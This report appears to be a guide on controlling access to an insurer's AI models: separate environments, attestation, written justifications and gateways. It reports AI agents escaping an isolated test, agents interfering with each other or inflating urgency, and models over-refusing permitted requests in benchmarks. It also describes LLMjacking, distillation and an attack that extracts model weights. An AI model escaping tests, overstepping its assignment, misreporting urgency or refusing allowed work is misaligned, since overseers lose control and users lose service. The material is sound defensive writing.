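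These are suggestions, and organisations may meet the code in other ways. The advice on fraud data is stricter than ETSI's rule, which permits real training data in development, and following it could make the insurer's fraud model worse. A shared address may be the only link between two suspicious claims, and deleting addresses would remove that link. The insurer could instead replace each address with an identifier, using the same one whenever that address appears. This keeps the link, but anyone with the list matching identifiers to addresses can recover the addresses, so the list has to stay out of development.

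AISVS is more specific about what environments may not share. It sorts its requirements into three levels, where level 1 is for every AI system, level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 is for systems that face sophisticated attackers. OWASP advises most production systems to meet at least level 2. In the April 2026 text, section C3.4 has three requirements:

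- **C3.4.1 (level 1).** Environments do not share model registries, stores of prompts and policies, or the services that coordinate AI agents and give them tools.
- **C3.4.2 (level 1).** Prompt templates, agent policies and similar settings have a recorded history of changes, and someone approves each change before deployment.
- **C3.4.3 (level 2).** Training and fine-tuning are isolated from production endpoints, production agents and their tools, and the live data that production models look up.

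The first requirement rules out the common shortcut of keeping all models in one registry and separating them only by editable labels such as "test" and "production". Separate registries are safer, but the insurer then has to maintain several of them.

Isolating training matters because training jobs run a lot of third-party software. OWASP warns that a malicious component could reach the training data or alter the model. If the training machines could also connect to production, that component could attack the live service. Section C3.4 does not mention keys or passwords, so a company could meet it and still use the same key in every environment. Secodis's requirement for separate sign-in partly fills that gap.

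### Checking the conditions of a request

Separate environments do not protect against a thief who signs in to the right one with a tuner's stolen password, but conditions on requests can stop some of these attempts. When a tuner asks to start a fine-tuning job, the insurer's access system first checks her role, the model and the environment, then five more facts.

1. **Managed device.** The insurer puts a secret key on each laptop it manages. The laptop proves that it holds the key, and the access system looks up whether its disk encryption and security updates are in order. Developers can also work on a remote machine that the company manages. Microsoft's *Secure the engineering environment* recommends its Dev Box product for this, because the company can keep such machines up to date through its usual settings and policies.
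2. **Network.** The request has to come from the company network or an approved private connection. This blocks most outsiders, but not an attacker who has already broken into an office computer.
3. **Location.** The system estimates the country from the internet address. This is weak evidence, since a person can route traffic through another country.
4. **Time.** The system uses its own clock, because the user may be able to change the laptop's. Working hours suit tuners, but operators may have to repair production at three in the morning, so their rule should also allow access during a declared incident.
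5. **Attestation.** The machine that will run the job gives cryptographic proof of what software it is running.

Attestation relies on a security chip or a protected part of the processor. As the machine starts, the chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software before that software runs. It combines the fingerprints in order:

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(sᵢ))

Here sᵢ is the i-th piece of software, H is a hash function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins two values. The starting value m₀ is fixed. Changing any piece of software, or the loading order, changes the final measurement.

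The access system then sends the machine a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the final measurement, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The access system checks the signature, checks the number to stop an attacker from replaying an old answer, and compares the measurement with a list of approved ones. If all three checks pass, a key service releases the key that decrypts the weights.

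The full rule is

permit if the role table permits the action, and managed(laptop), and network ∈ N, and country ∈ C, and time ∈ W, and measurement(machine) ∈ A

where N, C, W and A are the insurer's lists of approved values for that environment. If the system cannot establish one of the facts, it refuses the request.

Here are two requests from the same tuner on the same day:

| Check | 10:40 | 15:10 |
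|---|---|---|
| Role, model and environment | Tuner, claims model, development | Same |
| Laptop | Managed and up to date | Same |
| Network and location | Company network, head office | Same |
| Time | Working hours | Working hours |
| Training machine's measurement | On the approved list | Not on the list |
| Decision | Permit | Deny |

A colleague added a debugging tool to the training machine's start-up software and restarted the machine. Such a tool might be able to read the weights from memory, so the key service withholds the key, even though the colleague meant no harm. The insurer can review the tool and approve the new measurement, or restore the old software.

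Every routine update to the start-up software also changes the measurement, so somebody has to keep the list current. Attestation doesn't show that the approved software is free of flaws, and it gives no information about the person making the request. It is most useful for protecting weights on machines that the insurer doesn't fully control, such as a cloud company's. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that ETSI's requirements for AI platforms include decryption tied to particular hardware and separate keys for each customer.

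### How separation breaks down

Teams often break the separation between environments by taking shortcuts. Someone fine-tuning a model might paste a production key into a development script to quickly compare their version with the live one. Anyone who can read the script can then call the production model, and the logs will show only the identity the key belongs to. Telling staff not to do this is less reliable than making the key unusable outside production, for example by having production refuse all connections from the development network.

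Test endpoints are another weak point. An engineer might open one to the internet for a demonstration and forget to close it. It could be running the full model with its safety filters switched off for an experiment, and perhaps nobody is watching its logs because it is only a test environment. The insurer can check for this by regularly trying to reach its test endpoints from the internet, which should always fail.

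Test environments also need limits on outgoing connections, especially when the model under test can act on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated evaluation reached outside systems, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*. OpenAI also disclosed a case at Irregular, an outside company that tests OpenAI's models' hacking abilities, where a configuration mistake gave models internet access during tests that were meant to be offline. Trying to connect out from inside the environment before a test begins is therefore a useful extra check that it is isolated.

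Temporary exceptions can do more lasting damage. Suppose the claims model starts leaving out injuries, and the insurer lets a tuner read the production logs for a week to find the cause. If the permission has no end date, it will probably outlast the fault. A few years of such exceptions could leave most tuners with access to production, even though the table still shows a dash. The access system should require an end date for every exception and remove the permission automatically on that date.

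Some exceptions, such as a network connection that an engineer opened by hand, never appear in the access records. ANSSI recommends regularly destroying and rebuilding the machines that run the pipelines, and storing no lasting data on them. If the insurer rebuilds them from an approved written configuration, any connection missing from that configuration disappears, and anyone who still needs it has to ask for it openly.

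## Requiring a documented business justification

When a tuner at the insurer requests new access, the access system can check her role, her laptop and the time of day, but not whether she needs the access. A person has to judge that, based on her business justification.

Writing down the reason for access makes the requester be specific. A tuner who writes that the claims model leaves out accident dates has had to decide which model and which fault she means. The approver can reply that a change to the system prompt might fix it. The stated task also limits what she can justify. Missing dates in summaries justify fine-tuning the claims model in development for a few weeks, but not access to the fraud model. Months later, a reviewer can compare her reason with the logs and check whether she trained the claims model on forms with dates. The reviewer couldn't make that comparison if the record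 held only the word "approved".

One justification for the role is enough for the insurer's 38 ordinary claims handlers, who call the claims model as part of their job. If each handler made 50 calls a day and had to explain every one, the insurer would collect 1,900 reasons a day and nobody would read them. Individual justifications suit rarer and more powerful actions, such as fine-tuning a model, reading production logs or copying weights. Anthropic, for instance, expects a reason with each request for access to its weights.

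### Where the requirement comes from

The idea comes from the need-to-know rule for classified documents, which requires a reader to have both a security clearance and duties that call for reading the file. Open Security Architecture's *AC-02 Account Management* reproduces an older version of AC-2, the account management control in NIST's general catalogue. In that version, access depends on a valid need-to-know that follows from a person's official duties, and on the "intended system usage".

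The current AC-2 implies that a requester must give a reason for access, but does not require it in writing. In The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 AC-2*, an organisation decides who must approve account requests. The later clauses, which G5 Cybersecurity reproduces, again make intended usage a basis for access and require the organisation to notify account managers when someone's need-to-know changes. An approver can hardly judge intended usage without being told what it is, but an organisation could comply by having the approver discuss it with the requester and sign the request.

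The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires a written reason only in certain cases. Its requirement 7 limits each person's access to what their work requires. According to WithPCI's *7.2.3 Required privileges are approved by authorized personnel*, the assessor compares each user's privileges with a documented approval and checks that an authorised person gave it. A signed approval would therefore pass even if it gave no reason.

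Requirement 8 is stricter about two exceptional situations, the use of a shared account (WithPCI's *8.2.2 Group, shared, or generic IDs*) and a person logging in through an account meant for a program (WithPCI's *8.6.1 If accounts used by systems or applications*). In both, the organisation must document a business justification, get explicit approval from management and limit the use to the time needed. An engineer at the insurer who signs in as the tuning pipeline would be in the second situation if the standard applied to that system.

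HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires a hospital to give a written reason in its policies for using whole medical records, but not for each use. Its "minimum necessary" rule limits staff to the health information they need for a purpose. The regulation, quoted in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, allows use of an entire medical record only if the hospital has "specifically justified" it as the amount reasonably necessary. According to *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US health department (HHS), a hospital meets this condition by naming the classes of staff who need whole records and including a justification in its policies, without reviewing each use. The rule does not apply when one provider discloses a record to another for treatment.

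HHS did not define what a good justification contains. Its advisory committee on health data, NCVHS (2016), asked it to clarify the elements of an adequate "specific justification" and give examples. An organisation that runs AI models also has to decide what a good justification contains, because the general standards contain no example of one.

### What the record contains

Here is a request that the insurer should refuse:

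> Fine-tuning access to the claims model, to improve performance. Ongoing.

This description would fit any fine-tuning job, so the approver has no basis for narrowing the access and a later reviewer could never find a breach. It doesn't specify the data, so it could cover training on claimants' medical letters. The word "ongoing" leaves the access in place after the work is over. The tuner also hasn't given her reason for asking, though she may have an excellent one.

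Suppose that Ana, who has kept her tuner role and given up the releaser role, makes a better request:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requester | Ana, tuner |
| Action | Fine-tune |
| Model | Claims model, starting from version 8 |
| Environment | Development |
| Task | Version 8 left out the accident date in 14 of 200 summaries of handwritten forms. Reduce this to 2 or fewer on a fresh set of 200. |
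| Why lesser access will not do | Three rewrites of the system prompt still left 11 dates missing. |
| Data involved | 2,000 closed claim files with handwritten forms, names removed |
| Approver | The manager responsible for the claims model |
| Expiry | 26 March, or when the new version enters test, if sooner |
| Evidence of use | To be added: job numbers, files that each job read, version submitted to test |

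The insurer should approve this request because it describes a fault that the approver can reproduce and a result that would show the work is finished. The entry on lesser access deserves the closest reading because it applies least privilege to the individual case. If Ana had not tried the prompt first, the approver could return the request and ask her to do so. Because the request names the files, the manager responsible for the data can object to their use, and a reviewer can notice if the job read anything else.

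The last field stays empty until Ana starts work. The training system should fill it in from its own logs, because someone who misused their access probably wouldn't record that accurately.

Length doesn't make the better request adequate, since four paragraphs about innovation and customer value would fail for the same reason as the first request. The record also doesn't prove that Ana is honest, because she could plant a hidden behaviour in the model during a job that matches every field.

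### The life of a grant

Ana starts by filling in the request. The access system enters her name and role from the staff directory, so she writes only the parts that need thought.

The request then goes to the manager accountable for the claims model. Her own team leader would be a worse choice, because he wants the fault fixed and wouldn't have to explain a leak of claim files. The manager can approve the request, refuse it or narrow it, perhaps to 500 files instead of 2,000. An access administrator then enters the decision. The insurer requires a second person to approve every grant, and the manager's approval meets that requirement. *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, a chapter of OWASP's AISVS, similarly requires at its strictest level that someone other than the requester authorise a fine-tuning run.

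On 26 March the system withdraws the access automatically. Ana keeps her account and her other grants, but she can't start another job on the claims model. The insurer has to decide in advance what happens to a job that is still running. Letting it finish is usually sensible, since stopping it would waste the computing time already used and the approver has already accepted its purpose.

Expiry keeps down the number of permissions that someone could misuse. If an organisation approves λ grants a month and each lasts T months on average, the number in force settles at

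N = λ × T

With ten access grants a month lasting one month each, about ten are in force at any time. If grants never expired, 360 would be in force after three years, most of them for finished tasks.

A grant may also need to end early. If Ana moves to another team on 10 March, her reason for access ends that day. AC-2 lets each organisation choose how soon account managers must be told about such a change. The version for US criminal justice agencies, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, sets the limit at one day. NIST's rules for contractors that hold sensitive government information, reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.01*, also call for disabling accounts that have expired or gone unused for a set period. The insurer could likewise end unused grants, since a tuner who has not started a job in two weeks may not need the access.

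If Ana hasn't finished by 26 March, she can ask for a renewal, but she must give a new reason. She might write that the model now misses 5 dates in 200, all on one type of form, and that she needs 300 more files of that type. The approver can check the log to see how many jobs she ran in the first period. A renewal button that copies the old text would remove most of the benefit, because the approver would be agreeing to a reason written weeks earlier.

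### Emergency access

Some faults must be fixed faster than this process allows. Under the insurer's table, nobody may edit safety settings directly in production, but at two in the morning the customer assistant might start advising injured customers not to see a doctor. Hospitals face the same problem more acutely. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis from Norway, argues that care is too unpredictable for strict rules and that in a crisis, making information available takes priority over privacy.

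Their usual answer is called "break-the-glass" access, after the cover on a fire alarm. A clinician can override the normal controls in an emergency, and *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* lists three conditions: she must give a justification, the system logs what she does, and someone reviews it afterwards. The override can still have limits. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a design in which an approved emergency request produces a signed token. The token specifies which records the clinician may see and for how long, and the system holding the records enforces both limits.

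The insurer could issue a similar token to the operator on call. It would only let her edit the customer assistant's safety settings in production, and it would expire at six in the morning. She would write a one-line justification, such as "assistant advising against medical care, blocking all health questions", and the system would immediately alert the manager responsible for the model.

Several operators might share the emergency account. According to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 8.2.2*, the payment card standard accepts a break-glass account as an exceptional shared account, but the organisation must confirm each user's identity before use and be able to trace every action to that person.

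On the next working day, someone who took no part in the repair compares the operator's written justification with the log. If she blocked health questions and also changed the assistant's tone, she has to explain the second change. Any change the insurer wants to keep then goes through development and testing as usual. The reviewer should also ask whether the emergency was avoidable. If an operator uses emergency access every Friday to restart the same program, she needs ordinary permission to do so.

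### Overriding a failed test

The other rules concern a person's access, but AISVS applies the requirement to a decision about a model. Under requirement 3.2.6, a model that fails its validation tests cannot go into production unless someone the organisation has designated in advance explicitly overrides the block and documents a business justification.

Releasing a model that failed a test is sometimes the safer choice. Suppose the insurer allows a new version of the claims model to copy a claimant's bank details into at most 1 of 500 test summaries. Version 9 does so in 3 and fails. Version 8, which claims handlers are using now, does so in 9, so blocking version 9 would keep the worse model in service.

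An adequate justification would give those figures, add a temporary safeguard such as masking account numbers on the handlers' screens, and set a date for a version that passes. "The team promised this release for Friday" may be a true business reason, but it has no bearing on the bank details. Naming the approvers in advance helps prevent a team under pressure from looking for a sympathetic manager.

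Requirement 3.2.6 applies only at level 3. At level 1, AISVS requires safety tests with pass and fail thresholds, but it doesn't require a failure to block deployment automatically. A company could therefore meet the lower levels and still release a model that failed, without recording a reason. AISVS also doesn't define an adequate justification, so an assessor might have to accept the sentence about Friday.

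### What happened when hospitals asked for reasons

Hospitals were collecting reasons for access before large AI models existed, and their experience is discouraging in some respects. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that gave staff access by role and let them go beyond it through exception mechanisms. Staff used these mechanisms so often and so widely that Rostad and Edsberg no longer considered them exceptions. The log was huge, and many of the reasons in it were uninformative or came from a predefined list. Rostad and Edsberg judged that auditing it for misuse was infeasible.

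*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites research on access control in Norway, which found that staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. The 12,298 people who did so made up roughly 45% of the users.

A hospital in Buenos Aires tried to ask for reasons more selectively. Before July 2013, any staff member with a valid login could open any record. The hospital then wrote rules to allow access in common situations. For example, a family doctor who had seen the patient within the last 180 days could open the record without giving a reason. Staff not covered by a rule had to choose a reason in a pop-up window or type one in. Alassia, Benítez and colleagues analysed the first year's 20.5 million accesses in *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*.

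The rules covered 85% of them, so staff still gave a reason about three million times. Roughly a third of those reasons were typed, and 52% of the typed ones were nonsense or acronyms with no clear meaning. In the second half of the year, staff typed reasons much less often. Alassia and colleagues suspect that staff had learned that "patient under my care" took only two clicks, but mention that the arrival of new trainees at the start of the first half is another possible cause. They could not check whether the patients were under the person's care.

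The readable answers showed which ordinary jobs the hospital's rules had overlooked. Nutrition staff accounted for 19% of the typed reasons, referrals for 12% and billing for another 12%, and the hospital planned to extend the rules to cover this work. Rostad and Edsberg similarly found that the informative reasons in the Norwegian log gave them starting points for redesigning access so that staff would need fewer exceptions. In both places, the written reasons did more to show where the rules were wrong than to expose individual misuse.

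Neither study compared a hospital that asked for reasons with one that didn't, so neither shows whether asking deters improper access. A nurse tempted to look up a neighbour's record may well hesitate if she has to give a reason, but she may also select a false one, such as "patient under my care".

### Working out the reason from other records

Fabbri and LeFevre took a third approach in *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011). They argued that typing a reason for each access would place a large burden on doctors, and proposed finding the reason in data the hospital already held instead. For example, if Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave on 3 January, the appointment explains why he opened her record that day.

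In this method, an explanation is a chain of database entries that starts with the patient and ends with the employee. One chain links Alice to her appointment and the appointment to Dr Dave. A longer chain adds an entry showing that Nurse Nick works with Dr Dave. An entry showing only that Alice had an appointment does not explain Dr Dave's access, because the chain does not end with him. Each type of chain is a template that a computer can test against the entire log.

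Fabbri and LeFevre tried this on one week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, covering about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. They began with four templates. Three were based on an appointment, visit or document linking the patient to that user, and the fourth on an earlier access by the same user. Together, the templates explained 90% of all accesses.

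The fourth template accounted for most of that, but it is weak evidence of a proper purpose. If an employee looks up a neighbour twice, it counts the second look as explained. When Fabbri and LeFevre considered only the first time a user opened a given record, the other three templates explained just 11% of accesses. The appointment book lists the doctor but not the nurses who work with her.

To fill the gap, they used six days of the log to find groups of employees who tended to open the same patients' records, such as the staff of the cancer centre. They then counted a patient's appointment with one member of a group as an explanation for another member's access to that patient's record. On the seventh day, the templates and groups together explained over 94% of all accesses. At the average volume of 640,000 accesses a day, this still leaves up to 39,000 unexplained accesses to examine.

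The groups also made it easier to explain accesses that never happened. Fabbri and LeFevre tested this by mixing real accesses with an equal number of fake ones, which paired users and patients at random. With data on appointments, visits and documents, about 93% of the first-time accesses that the groups explained were real. Adding laboratory, medication and radiology records lowered this to 66%, so about a third of the explained accesses were fake. Random pairs are also easier to detect than real snooping, because a curious employee is more likely to look up a colleague or someone on a nearby ward, and a shared group could then make the access look innocent.

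Fifteen years later, the field still lacks a good measure of success. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), a review of work on detecting improper access to health records, criticizes the early research for using logs with too little context, focusing on single providers and lacking validated metrics. The 94% figure is the share of accesses that have an explanation, and nobody knows how many of those accesses were proper.

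### When reasons become boilerplate

The hospital evidence supports the objection that people who must often justify their requests will learn which words get them approved, and that people who must often review requests will stop reading them. The organisation then has a complete file of justifications but no more control than before, and it may be worse off because the file reassures managers and auditors. NHIMG, an industry publication on the identities of programs and AI agents, similarly argues that requiring human approval for every AI output trains reviewers to rubber-stamp. It gives no data, but the two-click habit in Buenos Aires is consistent with its claim.

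The number of requests explains much of this. A hospital receives millions a year from people in a hurry, while the insurer might receive ten a month, few enough for a manager to read properly. The insurer loses that advantage if it requires a reason for every call to a model, or a new request for each of the forty tuning jobs that fixing one fault may take. The objection is therefore a good argument for asking rarely, but a weaker one for letting people train a model or copy its weights without giving a reason.

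Both hospital studies suggest that having requesters choose from a list of standard reasons works badly, even if it saves time. It makes sense to use fixed choices for facts that the system can check, such as the model, dataset and fault report number, and to have requesters explain in their own words what the task is and why lesser access would not be enough.

Expiry limits the harm when an approver grants a request carelessly. With a four-week limit, the access ends after four weeks unless someone renews it, and the renewal is another chance to notice the mistake. But short limits create more requests, and a manager who renews the same access every Monday will soon stop reading them. The insurer should match the limit to the length of the task.

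If auditors pick a few access grants each quarter and ask the approving manager to defend them, she has some reason to reject vague justifications such as "improve performance."

The most useful reply is to compare the stated purpose with the logged use. Sweden's data protection authority already expects care providers to follow up their access logs systematically, according to IMY's *Systematic follow-ups of logs*. The insurer can borrow Fabbri and LeFevre's idea and look for a chain from each fine-tuning job to a grant. A job j has an explanation if there is a grant g such that

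- the person, action, model and environment of j match those of g
- start(g) ≤ time(j) < expiry(g)
- data(j) ⊆ data(g), meaning that the job read only files that the grant lists

A job with no matching grant suggests that someone bypassed the access system. If a job matches a grant but read files the grant didn't cover, either the user's task grew or they used the access for something else, and the reviewer can ask them which. A grant with no jobs was probably unnecessary, and the approver should consider that when the same person asks again.

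This comparison is easier for the insurer than for a hospital, because Ana stated her purpose in advance, in fields that a program can match against the training system's log. The Michigan researchers had to guess each purpose from appointments and prescriptions. Only the free-text task needs a human reader, who can check whether the version Ana submitted leaves out fewer dates.

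## Controlling who may call the model

The insurer's claims handlers make about 1,900 calls a day without writing a reason for each, so a program has to decide whether to allow each call. This program is usually a gateway, which receives requests before they reach the model. It can't check requests that reach the model another way, for example through a forgotten test endpoint. HITRUST, which assesses organisations' security, requires least privilege on three routes to a production model: APIs, the application built on the model, and tools such as agents and plugins.

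### The path of one call

Suppose a claims handler named Tom opens a claim file and clicks "summarise".

1. **Credential.** The claims software sends the request with a credential, which is a secret or a signed token that proves who is calling. The gateway rejects a credential that is missing, expired or cancelled.
2. **Identity.** The gateway looks up the account that the credential belongs to. The claims software has its own account, so it must also pass on proof that Tom is signed in. Otherwise all 38 handlers look like one caller.
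3. **Permission.** The gateway checks Tom's role against the model and the environment. If he had altered the request to name the fraud model, it would stop here.
4. **Quota.** The gateway counts Tom's recent calls and refuses or delays the request if there are too many.
5. **Filters.** One safety filter inspects the request before the model receives it, and another inspects the answer before Tom does.
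6. **Log.** The gateway records Tom's identity, the model version, the time, the size of the request and the result of each check. It records refusals too, since a burst of them may be the earliest sign of a stolen credential.

The filters come late because they are often models themselves and cost computing time, while the earlier checks cost almost nothing.

These steps establish that Tom may call the claims model, but not that he may read this claim. The claims database has to check whether he may read it before releasing the file.

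### Keys and tokens

The simplest credential is an API key, a long string that works for anyone who has it until somebody cancels it. A short-lived token does the same job but expires by itself. If a credential lasts for a time L and a thief copies it at a random moment, it has L/2 left on average:

| Credential | Lifetime | Average time left when stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Key that nobody replaces | Unlimited | Until somebody notices |
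| Key replaced weekly | 7 days | 3.5 days |
| Token | 1 hour | 30 minutes |

A program needs some way to get its tokens, and storing a permanent password for this would bring back the original problem. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* instead uses an identity the program already has. Suppose the insurer's website also called one of Anthropic's Claude models. The cloud platform running the website would give it a signed statement of its identity, which the website would send to Anthropic. Anthropic would check the signature, compare the statement with rules the insurer had set, and return a short-lived token tied to a service identity. According to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, each program can then have its own roles and audit trail in place of a shared key.

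A thief can still request new tokens for as long as he controls the website's machine. The insurer also has to write the rules narrowly, because a rule that accepts any program in its cloud account would let a test script call the model as the website.

### Why the model can't enforce permissions itself

A rule in the system prompt, such as "discuss fraud scores only with fraud investigators", is an unreliable substitute for these controls. The model receives the rule, the user's statement that they are an investigator and the contents of the claim file all as text, and it may give different answers to the same question on different days.

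OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well models apply such rules. Given a user's permissions and a request, the model must decide whether to grant full, partial or no access. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) notes that even strong models of the time struggled when several rules interacted. With one permission, GPT-4.1 scored between 0.72 and 0.86 out of 1, depending on the type of decision, but its score fell to about 0.26 with five permissions.

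Klisura and colleagues tested models that turn questions into database queries. Each user had a role that allowed only certain tables and columns, and the model had to refuse anything else. Results improved when one model wrote the query and another checked it against the policy. GPT-4o-mini's score for refusing correctly rose from 0.70 to 0.85 on one set of databases. Longer policies made every system less reliable. Klisura and colleagues determined the correct decisions with an ordinary program that compared the query with the permissions, so a company with such a database has little reason to use a model instead.

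Those models are old, and newer ones do better but are still not dependable. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 135 pairs of scenarios for AI agents. The request is the same in both scenarios of a pair, but one fact about authority differs, such as whether a verified colleague or an unknown outsider wrote a memo. A model passes a pair only if it acts in the authorised scenario and refuses in the other. Ten leading models from the spring of 2026 passed 5.8% of pairs when they received no information about authority, as in the four agent systems that Siu and colleagues audited. They passed 49% when they received verified source labels and a list of the user's permissions.

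Siu and colleagues also calculated that an outside check blocking every unauthorised action would raise the pass rate only to 63%. The check would not help with the 37% of allowed requests that the models failed to carry out, often on the ground that the material was sensitive.

In *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) tested more recent models on office tasks where the agent must find out for itself whether a request is allowed. The best of 11 configurations passed 59.8% of the paired tasks. In the unauthorised cases, 78.3% of violations came from agents opening a protected record before checking whether they were allowed to. For example, an agent might correctly refuse to pay a supplier nobody had verified, but only after reading the supplier's bank details. Zhao and Lin chose these tasks partly because they were hard, so the failure rate in ordinary work is probably lower. On a separate set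 of tasks with protected records, telling the agents which checks to perform raised success to between 97% and 100% for all four models tested. Good instructions are therefore worth writing, but Zhao and Lin treat the agent's judgement as one layer of defence alongside technical enforcement.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for trusting newer models. In its tests, two agents competed for shared resources, and each could interfere with the other's work, though its assignment didn't cover that. In the condition most favourable to interference, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 episodes, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did so in none of 100. However, behaviour can change with the next version of a model, and an outside check doesn't depend on how the model behaves. In Kanchi's tests, an outside check blocked every act of interference by the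 models that did interfere. It did not stop an agent from exaggerating the urgency of its own task to jump the queue, because the agent was allowed to edit that task.

### Stolen keys and exposed endpoints

Attackers look for models that anyone can call. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests were searches for reachable models, attempts to use stolen API keys, and probes for exposed configuration files.

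One group of attackers mistook the decoy for a real model and sent it the full instructions for an attack agent. The agent was to run for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human, using the stolen model to plan and carry out break-ins, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software. Symantec calls the theft of access to someone else's model LLMjacking. The owner pays for the computing, while the attacker stays anonymous and avoids being banned by a provider. The targets include hastily built internal test systems and the gateways in front of companies' paid accounts.

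The decoy shows what attackers attempt, but not how often they succeed against real companies. It also shows that limiting calls by internet address is a weak defense, since each address sent only a handful of requests on average.

### Copying a model through its answers

Some harmful callers have valid accounts. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which transfers some of the stronger model's abilities without copying its weights. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. But in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing it to Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

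A request to solve a programming problem looks the same whether the caller wants the solution or a training example, so a single exchange may not look suspicious. The provider has to look for patterns across many accounts, such as shared payment details or thousands of similar prompts.

Callers can also recover parts of the model itself, as Carlini and colleagues did in 2024 with two small OpenAI models. Their method relied on a property of a model's last layer. If h is the model's internal state, a list of d numbers, and W is the last layer's table of weights, the scores z for all possible next tokens are

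z = W × h

The model computes its tens of thousands of scores from only d numbers, so anyone who collects more than d complete lists of scores can work out d and, with more calculation, recover W in an equivalent form. The APIs returned only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, but they also let callers raise the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues could therefore get each token into the returned set and reconstruct the complete list.

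OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after learning of the attack. Carlini and colleagues suggested, as one defence, letting a caller use either feature but not both in the same request. This slightly inconveniences honest users who had combined them. The insurer's claims software displays only text, so the gateway doesn't need to send it token probabilities.

### What quotas can and cannot do

A common way to set a quota is to give each caller a store of credits that holds at most B and refills at a rate r. Each call uses one credit, so the most calls anyone can make in a time t is

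B + r × t

If the insurer gives each handler 30 credits and refills 20 an hour, Tom can make at most 190 calls in an eight-hour day. That is nearly four times what he needs, but a thief with his credential still could not summarise every claim in the database overnight. Quotas also limit the bill from a stolen key and stop one faulty program from using up the capacity everyone else needs. Counting the text processed as well as the calls is better, because one very long request can cost more than hundreds of short ones.

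The customer assistant is harder to protect this way because the website makes every visitor's calls through a single account, whose quota has to cover them all. Anyone who steals the account's credential gets the whole quota, so the website needs its own limit for each visitor.

A quota for each account fails when one caller has many accounts. If the caller wants M exchanges and has n accounts with a daily limit of q each, the time needed in days is

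M / (n × q)

With a limit of 1,000 calls a day per account, 16 million calls would take one account about 44 years, but 24,000 accounts could make them in 16 hours. Cutting the limit to 50 a day, the number one claims handler needs, would only extend the time for 24,000 accounts to about two weeks. To make the collection take a year, the provider would have to limit each account to fewer than two calls a day.

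The provider does better to reduce the number of separate quotas one caller can use. If it can link accounts that belong to the same caller, it can apply one quota to the group. It can also make accounts more expensive to create. If a fake account costs $1 with open sign-up and $200 when the provider checks company records, 24,000 accounts would cost $4.8 million instead of $24,000. A rich company might still pay that, and honest customers have to go through the same checks.

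### Tiers of access

Developers check users more closely as the access becomes more dangerous. With open sign-up, an email address and a payment card are usually enough, and everyone gets the standard safeguards. For more sensitive uses, a developer may verify the organisation behind the account. It may also vet some users and relax the safeguards for them, or release a model only to users it has selected.

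Relaxing safeguards for some callers makes sense because a filter checks only the request. A hospital's security tester and a criminal may both ask how to exploit the same flaw, but they differ in who they are and whether the system's owner agreed to the test.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an early example of exempting vetted users from filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic exempts some users with legitimate business needs after examining their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security. In a public test of earlier filters, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Someone with an exempt customer's key could skip that work, so Anthropic pays outside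 firms to watch for markets in leaked keys, particularly those of exempt organisations.

The largest current programmes are for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI says is now called Daybreak, has two tiers. It grew out of earlier releases such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model that came out in limited preview in May (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026).

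| Tier | Who may apply | What it is for | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Photo ID or business registration, a description of the work, multi-factor sign-in |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Also proof of testing expertise, background checks, control of devices and outgoing connections |
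| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Also authority to test such systems, and which tasks the Red Team tier blocks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations, governments | Defensive work such as code review and incident response | On request, identity, security capabilities and intended work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Advanced authorised tests and research into flaws | Similar information, with separate approval for the GPT-6 Cyber model |

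The evidence Anthropic accepts for the Red Team tier depends on the type of applicant. A company's own testing team must prove that the company has a security programme, for example with a current ISO 27001 certificate. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show its skill through certifications, public research or a redacted report. A small testing firm without industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted report or client reference from the past year.

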